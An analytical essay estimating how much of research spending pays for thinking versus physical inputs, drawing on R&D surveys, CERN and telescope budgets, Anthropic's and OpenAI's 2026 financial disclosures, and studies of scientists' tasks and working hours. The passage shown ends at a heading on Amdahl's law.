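Suppose a phase 3 trial has 1,000 patients who each make 12 visits, and each visit takes two hours of staff time. The visits alone take 24,000 hours of staff time, the equivalent of 13 people working full time for a year. If an AI system designed the trial in an afternoon and analysed the results overnight, staff would still have to examine patients at all 12,000 visits.

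Trials also involve a good deal of desk work, little of which resembles scientific discovery. Staff draft contracts, prepare documents for ethics committees, enter data and answer queries about missing values. Monitors can do part of their checking remotely when hospitals give them electronic access to records. All of this is cognitive labour, so an estimate that counted only the time of scientists and statisticians would understate the cognitive share of a trial.

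Many of the nurses and monitors work for hospitals or contract research firms, so drug companies' labour costs leave out their pay. This is one reason to think that the 54 per cent labour share in the pharmaceutical industry's survey returns understates the share of drug development spending that goes on pay. It is a much weaker reason to raise the estimate of the share spent on thinking, because many of these workers deal directly with patients.

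### Accelerators, telescopes and other large facilities

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, spends roughly half its annual budget on its own staff. Most of the rest goes to materials and services, including magnets, cooling systems and computing. Electricity costs much less than either, even though the laboratory uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours in a year when its accelerators are running.

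CERN's budget doesn't cover the pay of most of the people who do physics there. CERN employs about 2,500 staff, but more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its facilities, and universities and institutes in their own countries pay most of them. Suppose 10,000 visitors each spent a third of the year on CERN experiments, and a full year of each visitor's time cost 100,000 Swiss francs. Their work would add about 330 million francs to a budget of roughly 1.3 billion, raising the labour share from a half to about 60 per cent. The cognitive share would probably rise by even more, since visitors spend much of their time on analysis.

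Comparable American figures are hard to find. The United States has 41 federally funded research centres, which universities, companies and non-profit organisations run for the government. They spent $31.8 billion on R&D in fiscal 2025, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. NCSES asks each centre about salaries, equipment, subcontracts and overhead, but its *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026) contains no table of spending by type of cost. In an earlier round of the survey, ten privately managed centres refused to answer that question because they considered salary information proprietary.

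The totals also depend on what counts as a research facility. The *FY 2025 FFRDC Questionnaire* excludes the construction and renovation of research facilities from the centres' R&D spending. Fermilab, an accelerator laboratory near Chicago, reported $392 million of R&D, 98 per cent of it basic research. This figure probably omits much of the cost of building new accelerators there. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which builds spacecraft for NASA, reported $2.3 billion, 80 per cent of it experimental development. That total presumably includes the spacecraft, because they are products of the laboratory's work rather than buildings it works in. Comparing the two totals would therefore probably understate Fermilab's spending on its largest instruments relative to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's.

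Reported R&D spending can rise by large sums without any new research when one centre changes its definitions. In fiscal 2024, Idaho National Laboratory began classifying all its work as R&D except manufacturing, security and protection, which contributed to a $964 million rise in its reported R&D in a single year.

### The labour inside an instrument

Nearly all the money for the James Webb Space Telescope can be counted as capital, because it went into building the telescope. NASA spent about $8.8 billion on development between 2003 and 2021 and planned to spend about $0.9 billion on the first five years of operation. European and Canadian agencies contributed instruments and the launch.

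Raw materials can only have been a small part of the cost. The telescope weighs about 6.2 tonnes, so NASA spent $1.4 million per kilogram on development, far more than the price of any metal in it. Most of the money must have gone on designing, making, assembling and testing parts that nobody had built before. Engineers and technicians, many of them employed by contractors, did that work using expensive test facilities that other engineers had built.

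A research organisation's accounts can count the wages of those engineers as part of the price of a purchase. Suppose a laboratory buys a magnet for $10 million. The manufacturer spends 40 per cent of that on its own workers, keeps 10 per cent as profit and pays 50 per cent to suppliers. If every supplier down the chain divides its income in the same way, the manufacturer pays $4 million in wages, its suppliers pay $2 million, their suppliers pay $1 million, and so on. The total approaches $8 million. The laboratory records the full $10 million as equipment, although 80 per cent of it went on wages.

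The wages that make up 80 per cent of the magnet's price include those of miners, welders, machine operators and drivers, so only part of that money pays for thinking. If a quarter of those wages went on design, calculation and paperwork, and that work became free, the magnet's price could eventually fall by up to 20 per cent, provided that the suppliers passed on the savings. Physical inputs would then become somewhat cheaper as thinking did. The effect should be larger for a one-off telescope than for a standard microscope, because the microscope's maker spreads the cost of its design over thousands of sales.

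Cheaper design also can't lower the cost of building an instrument that already exists. CERN's main accelerator took more than a decade to build and has run since 2008. A better design for its magnets would help physicists only once the new magnets were built and installed. The relevant physical input for research at existing facilities is therefore their full running cost. Part of the construction cost counts as cognitive labour in decisions about the next facility, but how much can't be measured from official breakdowns.

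### Mathematics and theory

Mathematics research budgets pay for very little besides people's time. American universities spent $1.2 billion on research in mathematics and statistics in 2024, at most 1.8 per cent of it on equipment. Universities reported about half of that equipment spending, or 0.9 per cent of the total, and NCSES estimated the rest. Most of the remaining direct costs are probably salaries, students' tuition, travel and computing.

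Overhead still reduces labour's share of spending in mathematics. At the average university rate, it would add about 32 cents to each dollar of direct costs. Even if all direct costs were salaries, they would then make up only 76 per cent of the total. Counting the people paid from overhead would raise the labour share, but they are mainly administrators and maintenance staff.

The survey also misses some of the thinking because, according to NCSES, it covers R&D that universities account for separately. If a mathematics professor works on a proof while paid her ordinary university salary, that work may not appear in the figures. Experimental scientists also think on their ordinary salaries, but they usually need a separate budget for the experiment. The omission therefore probably makes theoretical fields look smaller than they are and university research look more experimental than it is.

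Spending on theory is harder to isolate in other fields. Theoretical physicists share a budget category with colleagues who build detectors, so the average equipment share of 7.7 per cent is too high for theorists and too low for experimenters. Economists spend only 0.5 per cent on equipment, but some of them also pay for surveys or field experiments, which that figure doesn't include.

The table below orders several kinds of research by labour share. The company figures come from the business survey for 2022 and the university figures from the HERD survey for 2024. Differences of a few percentage points in the lower half mean little, because the missing wages could easily change the order. Clinical trials and space telescopes are absent because the studies and budgets above do not give a labour share for them.

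| Kind of research | Labour share | Main labour costs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | 80% | Staff of outside service providers |
| University mathematics | At most 76% (estimate) | Professors' research time without a separate budget; wages within overhead |
| Semiconductor companies | 64% | Engineers who build the manufacturing and test equipment |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 54% | Staff of hospitals and contract research firms |
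| CERN | About half | Visiting scientists; suppliers' engineers |
| University research, all fields | 48% | Wages within overhead |
| Metals companies | 38% | Workers who produce the materials |

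## What AI developers spend on staff and computing

AI research differs from the research described so far because its experiments run on computers. To test a new training method, a researcher trains one model with it and another without it, then compares the two. Her main physical input is therefore experimental compute, the computing used to run experiments and train models.

American software companies spend about 80 per cent of their R&D budgets on labour. Based on its accounts, the AI developer Anthropic appears to spend less than a third of its R&D budget on staff, even if every employee is counted as a researcher.

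AI developers use the same processors for several kinds of work. They run experiments, often on small models, to decide how to build a large one. A final training run then produces the model they release. Serving that model to customers then takes computing for every question a user sends. Companies generally record the cost of experiments and training as R&D, and the cost of serving paying customers as cost of revenue.

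### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic disclosed its finances in late 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. American law makes companies liable for false statements in such filings, so these figures are more reliable than leaks or press estimates. But the prospectus is still preliminary, and auditors usually check results for part of a year less thoroughly than annual ones.

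Anthropic's IPO filing has a single line for "compute and infrastructure", which covers cloud providers' fees, data centres, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The company spent $7.33 billion on these in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024 and 58 per cent of its operating expenses, based on figures in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

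That total includes serving customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates how much of it went to each use.

| Use of computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
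| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic does not publish how it divides its computing between experiments and final training runs. It treats its processors as one shared pool and had too few to meet customers' demand, which partly explains why the share for serving customers was low.

R&D World puts Anthropic's total R&D spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent on their continuing R&D. Computing therefore took at least 61 per cent of it. Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that the share was much the same a year earlier, because total R&D spending and spending on research computing both grew about fivefold.

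The staff share is harder to estimate because the available personnel figures cover the whole company, including sales and administration. Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, including $1.71 billion in the third quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). That leaves about $3.1 billion for the first half, which would be 32 per cent of R&D spending if every employee worked on R&D.

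Much of that pay came as stock. TechRadar gives an estimate of $1.1 billion for the third quarter, nearly two thirds of the personnel bill. Figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) imply the same amount. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash donations, was about $2.5 billion, or 15 per cent of revenue, but the company reported a loss of $0.6 billion. Charges for matching employees' donations explain about $2 billion of the $3.1 billion gap, and stock-based pay should account for the remaining $1.1 billion.

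The next table assumes that stock made up the same share of pay in the first half of the year. The bottom two rows also assume, purely for illustration, that R&D staff received two thirds of all pay.

| What counts as R&D staff cost | Share of R&D spending, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| All personnel, with stock | 32% |
| All personnel, without stock | 14% |
| Two thirds of personnel costs, with stock | 21% |
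| Two thirds of personnel costs, without stock | 9% |

Where a row leaves out stock, it is also left out of total R&D spending. As with other American companies, the figures that include stock are the better measure of what researchers cost. Leaving stock out cuts Anthropic's staff share by more than half, but lowers the labour share of American companies as a whole by only a few points.

Even the upper limit of 32 per cent is lower than the labour share of metals companies' R&D. But that figure counts final training runs as research. A final run is like an experiment, because nobody knows exactly how good the model will be, but also like building a factory, because the company then sells what the model produces. If half of Anthropic's research computing went on final runs, and those runs counted as production, the upper limit on the staff share would rise from 32 to 46 per cent.

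### Staff and computing costs over time

Quarterly figures show the trend better, but they cover only the company as a whole. The amounts below come from TechRadar, Sacra and Tom's Hardware, with some quarters calculated by subtracting one reported period from another.

| Quarter | Computing, $ billion | Personnel, $ billion | Personnel as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 2.05 | 0.49 | 19% |
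| January–March 2026 | 3.39 | 1.23 | 27% |
| April–June 2026 | 5.56 | 1.86 | 25% |
| July–September 2026 | 9.86 | 1.71 | 15% |

The share of spending that went to staff fell from 19 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 15 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The share was higher in early 2026 than in the summer of 2025, so the direction of change over shorter periods depends on the starting date.

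Changes in pay partly explain this. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of employees grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September, to 5,300, while the personnel bill grew by 250 per cent. The quarterly cost per employee therefore rose by roughly 30 per cent, to $323,000. Stock grants may have caused much of that increase. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, and after such a rise a company records a much larger expense for granting the same number of shares.

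The price of computing also changed. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If the short-term price was twice the long-term one, the quarter's computing would have cost $7.4 billion at long-term prices, and the personnel share would have been 19 per cent, the same as a year earlier. The whole decline in that share could therefore come from higher computing prices, with no change in how much computing Anthropic used relative to its staff.

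Computing's share of all Anthropic's costs fell from about 71 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 53 per cent in the first half of 2026, based on revenue and operating losses in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Sales and marketing costs, which include fees to the companies that resell Claude, grew sixteenfold over that year. The fall in computing's share is therefore of little use for judging research spending, and it is a reason to be wary of any "compute share" that doesn't specify which costs it is a share of.

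### OpenAI's reported figures

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has postponed its own share sale to 2027, and its filing remains confidential. Its figures come from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of audited accounts with matching totals, so the main figures are probably accurate. They are less reliable than Anthropic's because outsiders can't read the notes that define each item.

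OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Of the 2025 sum, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of computing. The leaked figures don't list staff spending separately. If the Microsoft payments bought only computing and the rest went to employees, the staff share would be 45 per cent, including any stock-based pay that OpenAI recorded under R&D. This is a generous upper limit, since OpenAI presumably also rented other companies' computers for research and bought data and software. The share without stock-based pay cannot be calculated.

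The limits of 45 per cent for OpenAI and 32 per cent for Anthropic come from different kinds of information, so the gap between them isn't evidence that OpenAI relies more on people. The real shares could easily be in the opposite order. Anthropic spent about as much on R&D in the first half of 2026 as OpenAI did in an average half-year in 2025.

Both companies also spent more on computing for R&D than on computing for customers. OpenAI's R&D payments to Microsoft alone exceeded its entire cost of revenue, which was $7.5 billion in 2025. But OpenAI's cost of revenue nearly tripled that year while its R&D spending grew by a factor of 2.5, so serving customers made up a growing share of the two combined. At Anthropic, the share of computing that went to customers shrank.

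### What a falling staff share would show

If staff did take a steadily smaller share of AI developers' R&D spending over several years, the trend could mean either that computing was replacing researchers or that researchers couldn't do without more computing, however expensive it became.

Take a fictional developer that spends $50 million a year on researchers and $50 million on experimental compute. Economists often assume that a company spends its money where it achieves most and that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant. On those assumptions, when the price of computing changes and wages don't, spending on computing relative to spending on staff changes by the following factor:

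(new price ÷ old price)^(1 − σ)

If the price of computing halves and σ is 2, the factor is 2, so the developer spends twice as much on computing as on staff. If σ is 0.5, the factor is about 0.71. The developer still uses more computing than before, but not enough to make up for the lower price.

| Change in the price of computing | Staff share if σ = 0.5 | Staff share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price halves | 59% | 33% |
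| No change | 50% | 50% |
| Price doubles | 41% | 67% |

The staff share falls in two of these cases: when computing gets cheaper and easily replaces researchers, and when computing gets more expensive but the developer has to pay the higher price because researchers are a poor substitute. When σ is exactly 1, the staff share stays at 50 per cent whatever the price of computing.

The trend in the price of computing would help to tell the cases apart, but it wouldn't be enough. A developer may also run larger experiments because researchers have learned that small ones are a poor guide to how a large model will behave. If the fictional developer quadrupled its computing for that reason, at unchanged prices, the staff share would fall to 20 per cent at any value of σ. The cause would be a change in what researchers can learn from computing. Wages also affect the staff share. If competition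 for a few hundred specialists doubles their pay and σ is below 1, the share rises even though the developer uses fewer of them.

Telling these explanations apart requires the prices and quantities of both researchers and compute, and preferably a price change unrelated to research progress. Company accounts mostly report spending, which is price times quantity. Statistical studies of substitution between researchers and compute try to get closer to the data needed.

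AI developers' spending also may not reflect what they would choose at today's prices. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic links the recent rise in its revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and it can't cancel many of its contracts. Computing's share of spending in a given quarter may therefore reflect a forecast made the year before.

The shortage of processors also makes experiments cost more than the accounts show, because Anthropic can't rent the processors it uses for them to waiting customers. If capacity that cost a dollar could have earned two dollars from customers, using it for research costs the company two dollars. Valuing all of Anthropic's research computing at twice its book cost would lower the upper limit on the staff share from 32 to 20 per cent. That probably overstates the effect, because a company that stopped developing new models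 might soon have fewer customers waiting.

### Computing that does the researchers' work

AI developers now use their own models for research and engineering work, so some of their computing goes to thinking that they used to pay staff to do. This computing counts as cognitive labour, unlike the computing used to run experiments.

Suppose a team spends $10 million on engineers and $30 million on experiments. It then replaces half the engineers with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and pays $5 million for the computing that runs them. The staff share of the budget falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent, and the computing share rises from 75 to 87.5 per cent. But thinking still accounts for 25 per cent of the budget, and the experiments haven't changed. Anyone who treated the whole computing bill as a physical input would wrongly conclude that research had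 come to depend more on experiments.

A workable test for separating computing that replaces staff from computing used in experiments is whether the company would still need it if a person did the thinking. When an agent writes a training program, the computing it uses replaces an engineer's time. The company would need the computing that runs the program even if an engineer had written it. The test works less well when a model generates thousands of practice answers for its own training, since no company would hire people to write them all. That computing is better treated as part of the experiment.

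Anthropic's figures mix the two, because the estimate of $5.93 billion for research computing includes the company's internal use of Claude. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that by Anthropic's own measure Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its R&D, and that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. These percentages are shares of work, and the cost of that work may be a much smaller share of the budget.

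Sacra describes a search of biological data in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, over 21 hours. Anthropic charges customers $20 per million output tokens for its Opus 5.5 model and $50 for Fable 5.1. At those prices, the search would have cost roughly $4,200 to $10,500, or 21 to 53 cents per agent per hour. This is a high estimate because it prices every token as output, and Anthropic charges less for input.

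At that rate, 30,000 agents running all year would cost $55 million to $138 million. Anthropic's research computing cost nearly $12 billion a year at the pace of early 2026, so the agents would account for about 1 per cent of it. This estimate could be far too low, because an agent that repeatedly rereads a large body of code could use many times the roughly 10,500 tokens per hour that each agent used in the biological search. With a hundred times as many tokens, the agents would account for about half of the research computing or more. The estimate could also be too high, because Anthropic pays less for its own computing than customers do. The split between thinking and experiments remains very uncertain without a count of the tokens Anthropic's agents use.

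Agents may bring other costs, such as the computing used to check their work. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic put 6 to 12 per cent of its computing into safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Any part of that spent on checking agents' work would count as a cost of thinking, as a research manager's salary does.

The division between staff and computing costs will matter more if Anthropic's plans succeed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", so that AI systems build their successors. Salaries could then shrink to almost nothing while the company still paid for a great deal of thinking, all of it counted as compute and infrastructure spending.

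The same shift has begun on a small scale at companies that buy AI tools. R&D World reports that the software company Jellyfish found bills for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached $252 a month per developer among early adopters. That is about $3,000 a year, or 1.5 per cent of the average salary and benefits of an R&D employee at an American company. In the national survey, this spending would probably appear under purchased services or "all other costs", outside the labour share.

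## How much of research pay is for thinking

The labour share of R&D spending is only a rough guide to the cognitive share. To estimate the cognitive share from it, we have to subtract the pay for hands-on work and add what companies spend on thinking as part of the price of a contract or a microscope.

The national R&D surveys don't measure how much of researchers' pay is for thinking and how much is for hands-on work. The closest evidence comes from lists of the tasks in research jobs, counts of researchers and technicians, and surveys of scientists' working hours.

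### The tasks in a research job

O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used it in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay published by the research institute Epoch AI. They judged which of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists need only abstract reasoning, by which they meant linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities, including coding. They identified six: standardising drug doses and procedures, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, and two kinds of advisory work. Only one of the six was among the five tasks rated most important.

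Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups. Tasks in the first group need only abstract reasoning, those in the second need complex computer use but no physical presence, and those in the third need physical presence. They concluded that much of research consists of physical manipulation and running long projects independently.

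Six of the 14 tasks is 43 per cent, but that is a share of tasks, not of time or pay. Weighting the tasks by their importance ratings gives 40 per cent. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses a steeper weighting, in which each extra point on a five-point importance scale doubles a task's weight. Applied to the medical scientists' list, it gives about 37 per cent. Neither weighting measures hours. The top-rated task, for example, is following safety procedures with toxic materials, which is vital but mostly happens during other tasks rather than taking up separate time.

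How the tasks are labelled affects the estimate much more than how they are weighted. Erdil and Barnett wanted to show that AI would take over many ordinary jobs before it could do the whole of a researcher's job, so it made sense for them to count a task as beyond AI's abilities if any part of it was. Cognitive labour is a broader category that includes any work someone could do remotely, so it covers planning and directing studies as well as the six reasoning tasks, making seven. Three tasks clearly need someone in the laboratory: handling toxic materials, preparing samples and using equipment such as electron microscopes. The other four, such as evaluating the effects of drugs and investigating how diseases spread, combine remote and in-person work. Thinking makes up between 50 and 79 per cent of the list, depending on how much of the work in those four tasks could be done remotely. If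 half of it could, the figure is 64 per cent.

Computer use also has to count as thinking. Erdil and Barnett had good reason to treat it as a separate obstacle in early 2025, but it is a much smaller one now that AI agents write most of the code at Anthropic. Tomlinson and colleagues, whose data come from 2024, name agent software as a particularly important advance since then.

Tomlinson and colleagues have a better-tested method for identifying physical tasks. They had GPT-5 label whether each of 18,796 tasks from the database requires touching or moving objects or people. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 200 tasks. One agreed with the model on 183 and the other on 184, and they agreed with each other on 181. So the answer is fairly clear for most jobs, but a random sample includes many easy cases from trades such as wiring and cleaning. The medical scientists' task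 "Study animal and human health and physiological processes" would be harder to label.

The same researchers, who worked at Microsoft, used 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to score occupations by how well it handled the kinds of work each involves. Mathematical occupations scored 0.32, engineers 0.22, physical scientists 0.21, life scientists 0.20 and science technicians 0.13. The scores depend heavily on a threshold the researchers chose, so a score of 0.20 doesn't mean that AI can do a fifth of the job. The order is more informative, and it is roughly what one would expect if mathematicians do the least hands-on work and technicians the most. Technicians still scored about three times as high as plant operators, who scored 0.04, which suggests that technicians' jobs include a fair amount of information work.

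A more basic weakness is that the database describes research so broadly. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the example of computer research scientists, whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything they do. Denain, Kwon and Ho, who wrote the proposal, instead list more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories, and split a task wherever AI might automate its parts at very different times. They also rate automation from 0 to 5 instead of yes or no, where AI "assists" at 2 and "leads" at 4.

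Some readers objected that Erdil and Barnett's essay neglects people and AI working on a task together. A graded scale partly answers this objection. A biologist who evaluates a drug's effects may spend a morning dosing cells and three days on the data, and a "no" for the whole task hides those three days. Another reader pointed out that human limits hold research back in ways a task list can't show. People can keep only a few things in mind, manage only a few hours of hard thinking a day and take decades to train. If so, today's pay for thinking may be a poor guide to what far more thinking would achieve, although it still measures what thinking costs.

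Some thinking, however, can't be separated from work at the bench. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of scientists' physical work, participants regarded human adaptability as irreplaceable in tasks such as careful pipetting and improvised repairs in the field. They valued AI most for help with memory, attention and record-keeping, and preferred it to stay in the background unless an error became critical. Such an assistant might prevent a ruined experiment, but the laboratory would still pay for the hours at the bench. Decisions that a technician makes while pipetting therefore count as hands-on labour.

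### Researchers, technicians and their pay

Staff statistics give a second way to divide the payroll. The table uses NCSES's *Domestic employment, R&D employment by sex and work activity* for companies with ten or more employees and its *Domestic R&D employees, by selected industry and R&D work activity* for smaller ones. In the table, "researchers" includes the managers of scientists and engineers.

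| American companies | R&D employees | Researchers | Technicians | Other support staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more employees, 2022 | 2,110,000 | 68% | 22% | 9% |
| – manufacturing | 1,008,000 | 68% | 20% | 11% |
| – other industries | 1,102,000 | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| One to nine employees, 2023 | 40,836 | 71% | 22% | 7% |

The proportions of researchers and technicians vary little. In 2021, 67 per cent of research staff at the larger companies were researchers and 23 per cent were technicians. Manufacturers need more workshops and test rigs than software companies do, but technicians make up no more of their research staff than in other industries. One likely reason is that technicians at software companies may write programs rather than work with instruments.

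Germany has relatively more technicians and support staff. Researchers make up roughly 60 per cent of its R&D personnel, counting companies, universities and public institutes together.

Researchers earn more than technicians, so their share of pay is higher than their share of jobs. In the fictional cell-biology laboratory, the two technicians earn on average 62 per cent as much as the other four people. If technicians and support staff at American companies earn 60 per cent as much as researchers, researchers receive 78 per cent of the pay. Researchers would receive 81 per cent if the other staff earned half as much as they do, and 68 per cent if everyone earned the same. With Germany's mix of staff and the same 60 per cent ratio, they would receive 71 per cent.

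None of this makes much difference to the result. If researchers spend 65 per cent of their paid time on thinking and other staff spend 25 per cent, thinking accounts for 56 per cent of pay with the American mix of staff and 54 per cent with the German one. How researchers spend their time matters far more than the mix of staff. If they spend 80 per cent of it on thinking instead of 65, the American figure rises to 68 per cent.

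### Where scientists' hours go

The largest recent survey covers professors. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) emailed about 131,000 professors at some 150 American universities between October 2022 and March 2023, and analysed 4,357 replies in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*. Respondents expected to work an average of 49 hours a week over the following five years.

| Activity | Share of hours | Hours a week |
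|---|---|---|
| Research, including supervision | 37% | 18 |
| Teaching | 27% | 13 |
| Administration | 16% | 8 |
| Raising research funds | 9% | 4 |
| Clinical work | 4% | 2 |
| Other | 7% | 3 |

Only 3.3 per cent of those contacted completed the survey. The respondents resembled other professors in their publications and grants, but medical schools were under-represented, and the hours are the respondents' forecasts rather than diary entries. The survey also treats research as one category, counting an hour at a microscope the same as an hour on a draft, which makes it harder to estimate the share spent thinking.

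At medical schools, professors of basic science spend more of the week on research. The Association of American Medical Colleges surveyed staff at 29 institutions between August 2015 and August 2018 and reported results for men and women separately. One of these groups spent 32.3 hours a week on research, 11.4 on teaching, 8.3 on administration and 1.9 on patient care. Research thus took 60 per cent of that group's time, but the figures again don't separate bench work from desk work.

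Grant applications and paperwork are easier to classify, since nearly all of it is desk work. In a 2012 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American funding agencies and universities, more than 13,000 lead scientists said that administration took up 42 per cent of their time on federal projects. Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators' time taken up by grant writing* reports that grant applications took up the largest share, 15.4 per cent.

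Myers and colleagues measured fundraising as a share of the whole working week, so their 9 per cent isn't directly comparable with these higher figures. Research and fundraising together take 46 per cent of a professor's week, and 15.4 per cent of that is 7 per cent of the week, which is close to 9. The scientists in the 2012 survey also estimated that better administrative support could cut their time on paperwork by a quarter. By their account, about a tenth of their time on federal projects went on work that didn't need a scientist.

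Few surveys ask about experiments directly. When The Scientist asked its readers, 347 of them reported working an average of 52 hours a week and spending more than half of that time performing experiments, writing and reading. A category that included grant applications and administration took only 5 per cent. Many of these readers presumably didn't run a laboratory. Compared with five years before, 37 per cent said they spent more time planning experiments and 55 per cent less time doing them. The magazine wondered whether graduate students were making up the difference.

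If so, surveys of professors overstate how much of a laboratory's work is thinking. The fictional laboratory's lead scientist does only cognitive labour, but the six people together spend just 58 per cent of their hours on it. Cognitive labour makes up a larger share of their pay, 68 per cent, because the lead scientist and the analyst earn more than the technicians.

Not all of a scientist's salary belongs in an R&D budget. In 2023, R&D was the main activity of 39 per cent of the 908,700 people with science or engineering doctorates working in the United States, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers*. Another 20 per cent mainly did management, sales or administration, and 17 per cent mainly taught. Companies' R&D staff come closer to working full-time on R&D. In 2022, 2.11 million employees did the equivalent of 1.94 million full-time R&D jobs. The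 calculation should therefore exclude the time professors spend teaching, but include the time they spend on grant applications when a research budget pays for it.

### Thinking inside purchases

Research purchases differ widely in how much of their price pays for thinking. A drug company that hires a contract firm to analyse trial data pays mostly for desk work. Much less of the price of a lab mouse goes to such work.

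American contract research firms spend about 54 per cent of their income from R&D customers on labour, which is the best guide available for bought services. If 56 per cent of that labour is thinking, as in the example above, thinking makes up about 30 per cent of the price. Licences should lower the average, because a royalty pays for an invention that already exists, and making thinking free won't reduce it until the contract ends or a substitute appears. The share of thinking in the business survey's "other" costs is unknown.

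If half of university overhead went on wages, and half of those wages paid for desk work, thinking would account for 25 per cent of the overhead. It accounts for a smaller share of the price of instruments and materials. In the earlier example of a magnet, thinking made up 20 per cent of the price, which is a reasonable upper figure for a custom-built instrument but too high for solvents and standard equipment.

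The laboratory would benefit from these savings only when suppliers lowered their prices, and a supplier may not have to if it is the only firm that makes the instrument.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below cover software companies, drug companies and university laboratories. They take each type of cost's share from the national surveys and multiply it by the fraction that plausibly pays for thinking. NCSES doesn't publish university salaries by field, so the estimate for university laboratories uses the average for all fields.

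| Share that pays for thinking | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pay, drug companies and university laboratories | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Technicians' and support staff's pay, same fields | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| All pay, same fields (calculated) | 41% | 56% | 71% |
| All pay, software companies | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| Services, licences, university overhead and companies' "other" costs | 10% | 25% | 50% |
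| Materials, equipment and universities' other direct costs | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The first row comes from the relabelled tasks of medical scientists, with the added assumption that each task takes the same amount of paid time. The third row combines the first two, with researchers receiving 78 per cent of pay. The second and fourth rows are judgements. Software staff can do nearly all their work remotely, but some test devices or maintain machines. The last two rows are based on the examples of contract firms, overhead and the magnet, and have wide margins.

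For drug companies in the middle case, labour contributes 56 per cent of 54, or about 30 percentage points. Services, licences and "other" costs make up 30 per cent of spending, and a quarter of that adds 8 points. Materials and equipment add nearly 2, for a total of about 40 per cent. The next table rounds the results to the nearest five points because the assumptions are too rough for anything finer.

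| Field | Labour share | Cognitive share, low | Middle | High | Middle, own payroll only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies | 80% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Drug companies | 54% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| University laboratories | 48% | 25% | 35% | 50% | 25% |

For software companies, the two corrections nearly cancel, so the labour share is a good estimate of the cognitive share. For drug companies and universities, the labour share is 12 to 14 percentage points too high in the middle case. It is not a strict upper limit, because the cognitive share is slightly above it in the high case. But the high and low cases are both unlikely, since each requires every assumption to be wrong in the same direction.

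Two assumptions account for most of the range at drug companies. Raising researchers' thinking time from 50 to 80 per cent changes the cognitive share by about 13 points, and raising the figure for services, licences and "other" costs from 10 to 50 per cent changes it by 12. The assumption about technicians changes it by only 3 or 4 points, and the one about materials and equipment by about 2. A diary study of industrial scientists or a breakdown of the "other" line would therefore narrow the estimate considerably.

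The last column is the better guide for a company or laboratory that adopts AI before its suppliers do. The middle column is better if thinking becomes cheap everywhere and suppliers pass on their savings.

This method doesn't work for AI developers, because part of their spending on thinking is counted as computing. The earlier estimates for Anthropic's staff and AI agents add up to a cognitive share somewhere between about 20 and 60 per cent in the first half of 2026.

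## From cost shares to the largest possible speedup

Thinking takes up roughly 40 per cent of a drug company's research budget, including the thinking that goes into the goods and services it buys. If all of it became free, each study would cost 60 per cent as much as before, and the same budget would pay for 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as many studies. This calculation applies Amdahl's law to money instead of time.

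### Amdahl's law and what it assumes

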